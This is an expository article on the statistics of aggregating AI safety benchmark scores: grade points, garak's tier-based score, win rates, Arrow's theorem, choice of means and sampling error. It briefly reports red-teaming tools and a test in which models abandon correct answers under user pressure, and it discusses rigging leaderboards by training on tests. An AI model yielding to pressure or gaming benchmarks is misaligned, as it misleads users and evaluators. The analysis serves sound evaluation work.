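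The sizes of the gaps are much less secure than the order. Anthropic leads OpenAI by 0.38 and OpenAI leads Google DeepMind by 0.27, but both figures depend on the points assigned to each grade. The Future of Life Institute's web page for the Index lists a coarser scale, with 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 points for A, B, C, D and F. If the pluses and minuses are dropped from the published grades, that scale gives Anthropic 2.5 and the other two companies 2.0 each, so OpenAI's lead over Google DeepMind disappears. A scale that put most of its range between D and D+ would make OpenAI's lead over Google DeepMind larger than Anthropic's lead over OpenAI.

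The Institute's written standards don't define the distances between grades. For risk assessment, serious harms are "well-controlled" at B, "mostly controlled" at C, "poorly controlled" at D and "uncontrolled" at F. Grade points make each of those steps worth one point, but a reader could reasonably think that moving from "poorly" to "mostly" matters more than moving from "mostly" to "well".

There is still a case for using grade points. Six of the seven reviewers work at universities, and they may have had the usual grade points in mind when they chose their letters. If so, the numbers would reflect part of their judgement. But the Institute asked only for letters, so this is only a guess, and it would be easy to ask the reviewers.

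### garak's tier-based score

The tool garak, which attacks systems built on language models and records how often the attacks fail, combines grades and averages in a similar way. garak's *Tier-Based Score Aggregation* describes how it reduces a whole test run to one number, called TBSA, between 1.0 and 5.0, where higher is better.

1. For each type of attack, paired with a method of detecting whether it worked, garak grades the system's pass rate from 1 to 5. It separately grades the system's Z-score, which compares its pass rate with those of a set of surveyed models.
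2. It keeps the lower of the two grades.
3. It groups the attacks by importance and uses only the top two tiers.
4. It takes the harmonic mean of the grades in each tier.
5. It averages the two results, with Tier 1 counting twice as much as Tier 2, and rounds to one decimal.

Suppose system A has grades of 2 and 4 in Tier 1, system B has two 3s in that tier, and both have a 3 in Tier 2. A's harmonic mean in Tier 1 is 2/(1/2 + 1/4), or 2.67, so its TBSA is (2 × 2.67 + 3)/3, or about 2.8, while B's is 3.0.

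The harmonic mean treats the grades as amounts with a true zero, although they are bands whose boundaries garak's developers set from experience. If the five grades were numbered 1, 4, 5, 9 and 10, their order would be the same but A would score higher.

| Numbers for the five grades | Harmonic mean, system A | Harmonic mean, system B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2.67 | 3.00 | B |
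| 1, 4, 5, 9, 10 | 5.54 | 5.00 | A |

Since the two systems have the same grade in Tier 2, the final score reverses as well. Equal spacing alone wouldn't prevent this kind of reversal. A system with grades of 2 and 5 has a harmonic mean of 2.86, below the 3.00 of a system with two 3s. If the grades ran from 3 to 7 instead of 1 to 5, the first system would lead by 5.09 to 5.00.

The minimum in step 2 depends less on how the grades are numbered, because the lower of two grades stays the lower under any order-preserving recoding that applies to both. But it assumes that a 3 for the pass rate and a 3 for the Z-score are equally good, which is doubtful. According to garak's page on tiers, a pass rate below 40% gets a 1 or a 2, and so does a Z-score below -0.125. If the surveyed models' results follow a bell curve, about 45% of them have Z-scores below -0.125, however safe the models are as a group.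 A system that resists 90% of attacks would get a 1 or a 2 for its Z-score if the surveyed models averaged 95% with a standard deviation of ten percentage points.

garak's *Calibration* acknowledges that a system can have a high pass rate and a low Z-score, which means that other models did even better. That is useful to know when choosing between systems. But the developers update the set of surveyed models from time to time, so a system's TBSA can change although the system hasn't.

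The 2:1 weighting applies to tiers, not to individual attacks. If a run had 20 results in Tier 1 and five in Tier 2, all with equal grades, each Tier 2 result would carry twice the weight of each Tier 1 result.

garak's developers chose the harmonic mean on purpose. They wanted uneven systems to score lower and failures to stay visible, and they concede that the score isn't necessarily "in a metric space", so distances between scores may mean nothing. They are also unusually blunt about its use. They call it a security risk to rely on TBSA instead of the full results, adding "Do not do this, do not let other people do this." They tell users to compare scores only between runs with the same version and configuration, and expect a system's score to get worse with newer versions. The software prints a checksum with each score, and if two checksums differ, the scores aren't comparable. garak's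 *analyze*, the reference for the code, calls the score "lossy and difficult to make comparable". A security team that follows this advice could still use TBSA to notice that something has changed between two runs, and then read the results to find out what.

### Counting wins

A publisher who trusts only the order of models on each test can count wins instead of averaging grades. *HELM Lite* (Liang, Mai and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of general capabilities from the same Stanford centre as HELM Safety, ranked models by mean win rate, which is the share of other models that a model beats on a test, averaged over all the tests. Liang, Mai and colleagues considered it dubious to average different metrics, whereas a win means the same thing whatever units a metric has.

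Recoding each test's scores with its own increasing function doesn't change mean win rate. Under the theorems on separate ordinal scales, only ranking by a single test could have this property, but those theorems cover only methods that compare two models using just those two models' scores. Mean win rate also uses the scores of the other models on the list, which Liang and colleagues name as its disadvantage.

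HELM Safety's results show what can go wrong. The table counts how many of the listed models Grok 4.3 and GLM 5.1 each beat, first when they are the only two listed and then with Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 added.

| Test | Grok, two listed | GLM, two listed | Grok, four listed | GLM, four listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| BBQ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
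| Anthropic Red Team | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| XSTest | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Total wins | 3 | 2 | 5 | 6 |

When the two new models are added, Grok's mean win rate falls from 60% to 33% while GLM's stays at 40%, so GLM moves ahead. Neither Grok nor GLM has changed, and Grok still beats GLM on three of the five tests. The new models score between Grok and GLM on three tests. GLM scores higher than Grok on two of those tests and Grok scores higher on the other, so GLM gains four wins and Grok gains two.

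The Borda count, which Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the eighteenth century, has the same flaw. On each test, the last of n models gets 0 points, the second-to-last gets 1, and the first gets n - 1. A model's points on a test equal the number of models it beats, so without ties the Borda count and mean win rate give the same ranking.

One solution is to count each model's wins only against a fixed panel of models, much as fixed goalposts stabilise a rescaled score. Against a panel of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, GLM wins four comparisons out of ten and Grok wins two, and adding other models to the ranking later doesn't change these counts. But the choice of panel may determine which model ranks first.

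Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, measured how large such changes can be on 11 benchmarks that rank by win rate. They took the top fifth of the models on each benchmark and searched for a subset of the remaining models whose addition would change the order most. On more than half of the benchmarks, at least one top model moved by half or more of the places available. The searches looked for the worst case, so a typical new entry would change the order less. Rankings tended to move further when the tests disagreed more about the models, which is a concern for safety batteries because their tests often disagree.

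### Arrow's theorem

Zhang and Hardt connect this instability to a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950. Arrow was concerned with voters and candidates, but tests can take the place of voters and models the place of candidates. If there are at least two tests and three models, no rule for combining the tests' rankings has all of these properties:

- The rule produces a consistent overall ranking from any possible set of test rankings. Consistent means that if A ranks above B and B above C, then A ranks above C.
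- If every test ranks A above B, the overall ranking does too.
- The overall order of A and B depends only on how each test orders A and B. This is called independence of irrelevant alternatives.
- No single test always decides the overall ranking.

Mean win rate fails the third condition, as the example of Grok and GLM showed. The theorem implies that any fix that uses only the tests' rankings must violate another condition.

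Arrow's theorem doesn't cover averages of scores, because they use more than the order of the models. Whether A's mean exceeds B's depends only on the scores of A and B. But averaging assumes that a point is worth the same on each test. Zhang and Hardt tested how much this assumption matters by replacing some of the correct answers on a test with random ones. In expectation, this turns every score x into ax + b, which keeps the order of the models on that test but gives the test less weight in the mean. Even when they kept at least 10% of the correct answers on every test, they could find mixtures of correct and random answers that moved some model by 18% to 71% of the available places, depending on the benchmark.

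### Pairwise majority and its cycles

Another order-only method compares models two at a time and places A above B if A does better on more tests. Adding a third model can't affect that comparison. But the method can fail to produce a ranking, as it does on HELM Safety. This is how the five tests order three of the models.

| Test | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GLM 5.1 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
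| SimpleSafetyTests | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GLM 5.1 |
| BBQ | GLM 5.1 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Anthropic Red Team | GLM 5.1 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| XSTest | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GLM 5.1 |

GLM beats DeepSeek by three tests to two, DeepSeek beats Gemini by four to one, and Gemini beats GLM by three to two. Whichever of the three a publisher puts first, another beats it on most of the tests. This would be true even if Gemini's suspicious zero on BBQ were replaced with any other score, because DeepSeek would still beat Gemini on three tests and Gemini couldn't beat GLM's perfect BBQ score.

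Majority voting also doesn't depend on the size of a lead. In the AI Safety Index, xAI beats Z.ai by one letter step in each of two domains, loses by four steps (F to C-) in a third, and ties in the other three, so it wins the majority vote. But when each company's grades are sorted from best to worst, Z.ai's are at least as good as xAI's in every position, so Z.ai has the higher mean under any single coding applied to all six domains.

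### When consistent rankings are possible

Cycles arise only from particular patterns of disagreement, which real results may not contain. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) studies three conditions, each of which guarantees that pairwise majority gives a consistent ranking and meets Arrow's other requirements. The voters are metrics, such as accuracy and speed, and each metric ranks the models on a dataset. The first two conditions also require an odd number of metrics, at least three.

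- Single-peaked rankings: someone can arrange the models in a line so that each metric has one favourite, and ranks models lower the further they are from it on either side.
- Group-separable rankings: any set of three or more models splits into two groups, and each metric places one group entirely above the other. Which group is on top can vary between metrics.
- Near-agreement: any two metrics disagree about the order of at most one pair of models.

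With three models, the first condition means that at least one model never comes last, and the second means that at least one never comes in the middle. The rankings of GLM, DeepSeek and Gemini meet neither condition, because in the table above each model comes last on some test and in the middle on another.

Gordienko and colleagues checked the conditions on HELM's results for MMLU, an exam-style benchmark with 57 subjects. At least one condition held on every subject in 46.5% of the 3,486 combinations of models and metrics they tried. Pairwise majority gave a consistent ranking more often than the conditions guarantee. It did so in 93.7% of all cases for individual subjects, compared with 66.6% for random rankings.

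These figures are encouraging mainly for metrics that measure nearly the same thing. The majority ranking was always consistent when all three metrics measured accuracy, but only 80.8% of the time when one measured accuracy and two measured efficiency. Most of the model sets had only three to five members, and the conditions held less often for larger sets. A safety battery that covers jailbreaks, bias and over-refusal is more like the mixture of accuracy and efficiency, so a publisher should check its own results before relying on majorities.

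For results that meet none of the conditions, Gordienko and colleagues recommend checking whether the majority ranking is consistent anyway. If it isn't, one model may still beat all the others. If none does, they suggest shortlisting the smallest group of models that each beat every model outside the group. Of 80 datasets from OpenML, a collection of machine-learning results, only four met a condition, but 40 had a consistent ranking and another 21 had an overall winner.

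HELM Safety's eight models have an overall winner. When scores are compared at two decimals, Qwen3.6 Max beats every other model, though it beats GPT-5.5 by only two tests to one, with the other two tied. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3 follow in that order, then GLM, DeepSeek and Gemini, the three models in the cycle, and Mistral Large 3 comes last. A publisher could report the three in the cycle as a group without an order, which would be more accurate than inventing one.

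### Gaming and medians

Mean win rate is hard to rig, however, which is a practical advantage for a public leaderboard. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) asked how many tests a developer would have to include in a model's training data to move it to first place if nothing else on the leaderboard changed. These were the medians over all the models on a leaderboard with 24 tasks and 4,507 models.

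| Method | Tasks needed, of 24 |
|---|---|
| Mean win rate | 22 |
| Arithmetic mean | 13 |
| Median | 12 |
| Pairwise majority | 12 |

Mean win rate is the hardest to rig because first place on a task counts the same whether the model wins by a fraction of a point or by 40 points. Under the arithmetic mean, huge gains on a few tasks can make up for mediocre results on the others. Gordienko and colleagues also prove that, under mean win rate, finding the set of tasks that takes the least effort to train on is computationally hard in general. This does not protect a battery as small as HELM Safety, because a developer could check all 32 combinations of its five tests.

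The comparison leaves out the kind of manipulation that mean win rate is most vulnerable to. A developer who can submit several models may be able to raise one of them in the ranking by adding others that lower its rivals' win rates. This does not work with the arithmetic mean. Mean win rate is therefore a better choice when the publisher controls which models are listed.

The median is the simplest method whose results hold under any recoding applied to all the grades. If we take the lower of each company's two middle letters, Anthropic gets a B-, OpenAI and Google DeepMind get a C, Meta gets a D+, Alibaba Cloud gets a D-, and the other four companies get an F. This result is robust but crude, because it hides Anthropic's D+ for existential safety and all the differences among the bottom four companies.

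Medians would be more useful one step earlier, when the reviewers' grades are combined within each domain. If the Institute reported the median letter for each domain, the domain grades wouldn't depend on grade points, and one unusually harsh or generous reviewer would have little effect on them.

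## Whether the choice of average changes the ranking

Two models with close scores can swap places when the type of average changes, as GLM 5.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro did on HELM Safety. Several research teams have examined how often this happens across a whole leaderboard by recalculating their own rankings with other formulas. Most of the order usually stays the same, but first place can change. The figures that show the most stable rankings also come from a test of capability rather than safety.

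### Three recalculated rankings

*ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well 26 language models handle very long texts. Each model gets three scores, one for basic operations such as retrieval, one for applied tasks such as understanding code, and one for a holistic assessment. The overall score is their harmonic mean. When the arithmetic or geometric mean was used instead, the rank correlation with the original order was at least 0.995 and no model moved more than three places. Using the lowest of the three scores changed the ranking more. For texts of up to 128,000 tokens (word fragments), the correlation was 0.945 and at least one model moved seven places.

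These recalculations changed only how the three scores were combined. Two of the scores are themselves arithmetic means over several kinds of task, and the third averages two benchmarks, so stronger results had already partly offset a weak result on one test before the harmonic mean could penalise it.

*ProMoral-Bench* (Thomas, Shiromani and colleagues, 2026) mainly ranks prompting strategies, comparing ten of them on four models. Each strategy received a competence score, based on ethical judgements, and a safety score, based on resisting jailbreaks without refusing harmless requests. The paper combined the two scores with a harmonic mean, an arithmetic mean, a geometric mean, and a harmonic mean that gave one easy ethics test half its usual weight. The top three strategies were the same under all four rules, and no strategy moved more than one place.

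That result was close to guaranteed, because the two leading strategies, which both show the model worked examples, beat the other eight on both competence and safety. Any average that rises when both scores rise would put them in the top two.

The four models differ more in their strengths, and here the formula matters. The arithmetic means and minimums below follow from the published scores.

| Model | Competence | Safety | Arithmetic mean | Harmonic mean | Minimum |
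|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.800 | 0.710 | 0.755 | 0.752 | 0.710 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.722 | 0.596 | 0.659 | 0.653 | 0.596 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.688 | 0.626 | 0.657 | 0.655 | 0.626 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.621 | 0.639 | 0.630 | 0.630 | 0.621 |

Claude is second by arithmetic mean, third by harmonic mean and last by minimum. GPT-4.1 leads on both scores, so it ranks first under any average. Thomas and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the other three on the harmonic mean, so a reader should probably treat them as tied.

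*PRISM-VLM* (Park and Kim, 2026) reports the largest changes, in a test of 42 small models that take images as well as text. Two of its seven scores are closely related to safety: whether a model invents things that aren't in the picture, and whether it abandons a correct answer when the user pushes back. Some models moved by up to ten places between the arithmetic and harmonic means, but the rank correlation between the harmonic mean and each alternative average was at least 0.94.

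One very low score can make a model's rank depend on the choice of average. Claude Haiku 4.5 scores 0.078 for standing by its answers and between 0.37 and 0.84 on everything else. Its arithmetic mean is 0.553, well above the 0.460 of InternVL3.5-1B, a much weaker model on most of the tests. But its harmonic mean is only 0.305, compared with 0.361 for InternVL3.5-1B, because the harmonic mean is based on the sum of the scores' reciprocals, and the 0.078 accounts for more than half of that sum.

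Claude's bad score depends on what the test counts as a failure. The test applies pressure in three steps, and only the last suggests a specific wrong answer. When Park and Kim counted only the cases where a model adopted that wrong answer, Claude's score rose from 0.08 to 0.78, which would double its harmonic mean to about 0.61. They call the new score an upper bound, since a model that gives way earlier never sees the wrong answer. Across all 42 models, the ranking under the new definition had a correlation of only 0.88 with the old one, a bigger change than any switch of average produced.

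Park and Kim chose the harmonic mean partly because it was harder to predict from plain accuracy than the other two means. That is a weak reason, since a score that puts too much weight on one odd result can also be hard to predict.

### When the order is stable

Diewert's approximation for the gap between the Carli and Jevons indices also applies to sub-scores, and it helps to explain these results. If a model's sub-scores are moderately uneven, with arithmetic mean A and variance s², their geometric mean is lower than A by about s²/(2A) and their harmonic mean by about s²/A. Switching from the arithmetic mean to either of these reverses the order of two models if the leader's score falls more than the other's and the difference is larger than its original lead.

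ATLAS has an example near the top of its ranking for texts of up to a million tokens.

| Model | Basic operations | Applied tasks | Holistic assessment | Arithmetic mean | Harmonic mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.19 | 63.99 | 71.72 | 70.97 | 70.55 | 63.99 |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.64 | 56.32 | 72.49 | 69.15 | 67.77 | 56.32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.25 | 66.41 | 73.37 | 68.68 | 68.52 | 66.25 |

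GPT-5.5 leads Gemini by 0.47 on the arithmetic mean, but Gemini leads on the harmonic mean, whose penalty is about 1.28 for GPT-5.5 and about 0.16 for Gemini.

Penalties rarely reverse an order when the sub-scores are strongly correlated across models. A model that is better on one test is usually better on the others, and if it is better on all of them, every sensible average ranks it higher. In ATLAS, the basic and applied scores had a rank correlation of 0.88 at this length. In PRISM-VLM, the score for standing by an answer had a correlation of at most 0.26 with any other score, so a model's scores could be very uneven.

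Safety batteries look more like the second case, because the eight safety benchmarks that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues studied were almost uncorrelated on average. The 0.995 from ATLAS is therefore poor evidence that the choice of average won't matter for safety.

### What a high rank correlation can hide

The ATLAS table contains another surprise. Claude leads by arithmetic and harmonic mean, but Gemini leads by minimum, and the rank correlation between the harmonic and minimum rankings is 0.988. The usual formula for this correlation explains how both can be true. If d is the number of places a model moves and n is the number of models, then without ties

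ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

With 26 models, swapping the first two gives a Spearman's ρ of 0.9993. Even if the leader fell to fourth place and the next three each moved up one, ρ would still be 0.996. The formula gives a swap at the top the same weight as a swap at the bottom, while most readers care far more about the top. A publisher who reports a rank correlation should also say whether the leader changed and how far any model moved.

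### The EuroSafeAI Systemic Risk Index

EuroSafeAI, which also publishes the human rights and democracy ratings mentioned at the start, has a second index that lets readers change the formula. To build it, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026, *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*) grouped 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks under four risks listed in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They tested 18 models on each item in its original form, in four versions with changed wording or framing, and in a simulated workplace scenario. The original form doesn't count towards the score because models may have seen it in training.

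Readers can switch between two views. The average view uses all the altered versions of an item. The worst-case view takes the arithmetic mean of each item's lowest score. Switching to the worst-case view lowers every model's score, by 14.8 points for Claude Sonnet 5 and by 36.6 for Llama 3.1 8B.

The order hardly changes. No model moves more than two places, and the rank correlation between the two views, calculated from the published scores, is 0.988. But three models that look identical on average separate clearly:

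| Model | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.4 | 35.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.4 | 50.3 |
| Qwen 3.7 Flash | 72.3 | 49.3 |

Someone worried about users who keep rephrasing a request has a good reason to avoid Llama here, but the average does not reflect it.

The size of the fall is harder to interpret. If a model passed each of five versions 90% of the time, independently, it would pass all five only 59% of the time, and adding more versions would lower the figure further. Worst-case scores are therefore comparable only when they come from the same number of attempts. Mistakes in the test can also lower them. A human rater judged that 83% of 96 sampled rewrites kept the original harm, but only 67% of those about manipulation did. If a rewrite accidentally makes a request harmless, a model that helps may get a low score for it, and the worst-case method will use that score.

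The choice of average across the four risks affects how the companies rank. The dashboard's overall worst-case figure matches the plain mean of the four risk scores, which puts xAI third and Z.ai fourth.

| | Weapons | Cyber offence | Loss of control | Manipulation | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 65.4 | 71.2 | 60.2 | 41.4 | 59.6 | 58.4 | 57.1 | 41.4 |
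| Z.ai | 62.8 | 61.1 | 65.0 | 48.1 | 59.3 | 58.9 | 58.4 | 48.1 |

Z.ai is ahead under the other three averages. The weights deserve as much attention as the choice of average. A single benchmark measures loss of control and so counts for a quarter of the total, while eleven sets of questions on manipulation share another quarter.

A slider also lets readers mix capability into the score. With s for the safety score, c for the model's score on Artificial Analysis' index of general capability, and w for the slider's position between 0 and 1, the result is

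score = s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w

Suppose a model's combined score is the weighted geometric mean of its safety score and its lack of capability, measured as 100 minus its capability score. The weight on lack of capability, w, runs from 0, where only safety counts, to 1, where safety doesn't count at all. If one model scores 80 on safety and 60 on capability, and another scores 60 and 20, the first ranks higher until w reaches about 0.29. Above that, the second ranks higher, although it is both less capable and less safe.

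Emmerson and colleagues reasonably want to show that risk depends on what a model can do as well as how it behaves, but the formula does this badly. Serious harm from misuse requires a model that is both willing and able to help, so a perfectly safe model should pose little risk however capable it is. With the slider at the midpoint, a model with perfect safety and a capability of 65 scores only 59. A model with a safety score of 0 and no capability scores 0, the worst possible result, although it couldn't help anyone do much. Multiplying 100 − s by c, where s is the safety score and c is capability, would treat both models as low risk.

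The team also asked 21 volunteers to explore the dashboard and rate their agreement with 13 statements from 1 to 5. Counting a 4 or 5 as agreement, 20 agreed that they understood what the score represents, but only 10 agreed that they understood what it doesn't represent. Twelve agreed that the dashboard makes clear that one total isn't enough to call an organisation safe. This was a small convenience sample reporting on its own understanding, so real comprehension may be worse.

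### Sampling error

The comparisons so far treat sub-scores as exact, but a model that passes 80% of 400 prompts might pass 78% or 82% of another 400 like them. Let pᵢ be the model's safe rate on test i and mᵢ the number of prompts. If the prompts are independent, the observed rate has a variance of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/mᵢ. For the arithmetic mean of n tests, these variances add up and the division by n comes out of the square root:

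SE(A) = (1/n) × √[Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/mᵢ]

For the geometric mean, it's easier to work with logarithms, because ln G is the arithmetic mean of the ln pᵢ. A small error e in pᵢ changes ln pᵢ by about e/pᵢ, so the variance of ln pᵢ is the variance above divided by pᵢ²:

SE(ln G) ≈ (1/n) × √[Σ (1 − pᵢ)/(mᵢpᵢ)], and SE(G) ≈ G × SE(ln G)

Here are the results for GLM and DeepSeek on HELM's five tests.

| | GLM 5.1 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM's lead | Standard error of the lead |
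|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.812 ± 0.010 | 0.806 ± 0.007 | 0.006 | 0.012 |
| Geometric mean | 0.783 ± 0.012 | 0.780 ± 0.008 | 0.003 | 0.014 |

GLM's lead is at most half a standard error, so the data don't show which model is better by either mean. More than 60% of the variance in GLM's arithmetic mean comes from SimpleSafetyTests, which has only 100 prompts. Adding prompts to that test would reduce the uncertainty far more than adding them to BBQ.

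These figures are approximate. HELM gives half marks for some replies, which makes the true error smaller, while groups of related questions can make it larger. The error of the lead is also calculated as if the two models' results were independent. But both models answered the same prompts, and if they tend to fail on the same ones, the error of the lead is smaller than the table shows.

The same method works for any smooth average. Each sub-score's standard error is multiplied by its marginal weight, and the combined standard error is the square root of the sum of the squared results. Huang and colleagues did this for their harmonic mean and checked it with 100,000 simulated draws per model, which gave intervals that agreed to within about 0.4%. Their published intervals weaken the evidence that the choice of average changes the winner in ATLAS. Claude leads Gemini by 2.0 points on the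 harmonic mean, with a 95% margin of about 2.0 if the errors are independent. Gemini leads by 2.3 points on the minimum, with a margin of about 3.1.

Resampling is simpler when the formula has many steps. Park and Kim made 2,000 new test sets by drawing items at random from the old one, with repeats allowed, and recalculated every model's score on each set. They counted two models as separated if the middle 95% of the differences between their scores excluded zero. Their harmonic mean separated 97% of the 861 pairs of models, compared with 89% for average accuracy on the original benchmarks. This is good evidence that the score is repeatable, but it doesn't show that the score measures the right thing. Park and Kim say they haven't shown that it predicts how models perform in use.

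### Ratios of rare failures

Geometric means of failure rates depend on ratios, and ratios are very unstable when failures are rare. Suppose model A fails once in 1,000 prompts and model B fails three times. B's failure rate is three times A's. The standard error of the logarithm of that ratio is

√(0.999/1 + 0.997/3) = 1.15

With three failures for one model and one for the other, a 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 0.3 to 29. The approximation is crude with so few failures, but a better method would still give a wide interval. If the two models were equally safe, four failures would split at least this unevenly 62.5% of the time. The estimated difference between the rates is much more precise, at 0.2 percentage points with a margin of error of about 0.4.

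If this were one of five tests, going from one failure to three would raise the geometric mean of the failure rates by 25% and the arithmetic mean by 0.04 percentage points. With ten times as many prompts and the same rates (10 failures against 30), the interval for the ratio would shrink to between 1.5 and 6.1, enough to conclude at least that B is worse.

When a model has no failures, the formula for the standard error gives zero, which is too confident. A common rule is that no failures in m prompts are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of up to about 3/m. AILuminate has about 1,000 prompts for each hazard, so even no failures on a hazard can't rule out a rate of 0.3%, which is three times the limit for AILuminate's top grade.

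### What to publish beside the number

The most useful additions are the sub-scores and the number of prompts behind each, which let a reader apply other weights, spot a suspicious zero and estimate the sampling error. On the EuroSafeAI dashboard, readers can open each risk to see its benchmarks. The dashboard also shows some results that don't count towards the grade, including how often models answer legitimate security questions. Anthropic's models score 54.6 on that test and Mistral's 98.8, the reverse of their order on cyber offence.

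A publisher can also report a range of ranks across the formulas it would be willing to defend. On the EuroSafeAI worst-case scores, Anthropic is first and OpenAI second under all four averages. Z.ai and xAI each have a range of 3–4, Google and Alibaba each have a range of 5–6, and Meta, DeepSeek and Mistral are always seventh, eighth and ninth. The publisher should choose the formulas before seeing the results and leave out any that make no sense for the tests in question, so that nobody can pick formulas to widen or narrow the range. The range reflects only the choice of formula, so the publisher should report sampling error too.

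Minimum thresholds suit buyers who need a decision more than a ranking. A school might require a safe rate of at least 0.80 on HarmBench and then compare only the models that pass. It wouldn't have to decide how to weigh bias against jailbreak risk, but it would still have to justify the 0.80 and allow for sampling error. GLM scores 0.80 on 400 prompts, so its true rate could plausibly be from 0.76 to 0.84. If the school required the lower end of that interval to be at least 0.80, a model would need to score about 0.84.

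*ARIA*, a set of slides from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) about its evaluation programme of that name, introduces CoRIx, which measures how well an AI system keeps working across real-world settings. The output is a tree, "Not a single real-valued score". Individual answers from users and annotators are at the bottom, broader qualities such as safety and fairness are near the top, and each node summarises the ones below it. Each node can use its own method, such as a weighted average, a chart or a paragraph of text.

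The slides work through an invented example. Three users answer a question with 2, 4 and 3 out of 4, and the median, 3, is rescaled to 0.75. Averaging this with the score for a second question gives 0.375 for users' perceptions, and averaging that with the annotators' score of 0.533 gives 0.454 for field testing. Red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make the system fail, scores 0.838. The fairness node takes the higher of these two scores, 0.838, which is sensible if higher means riskier. The top level is a chart that shows fairness beside three other qualities without averaging them.

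CoRIx still has the problems of averaging, since its lower levels take means of ratings whose spacing nobody has justified. But each choice is visible and applies to only a few results at a time. A reader who sees 0.838 for fairness can look one level down, find 0.454 for field testing, and decide whether taking the maximum was the right rule.
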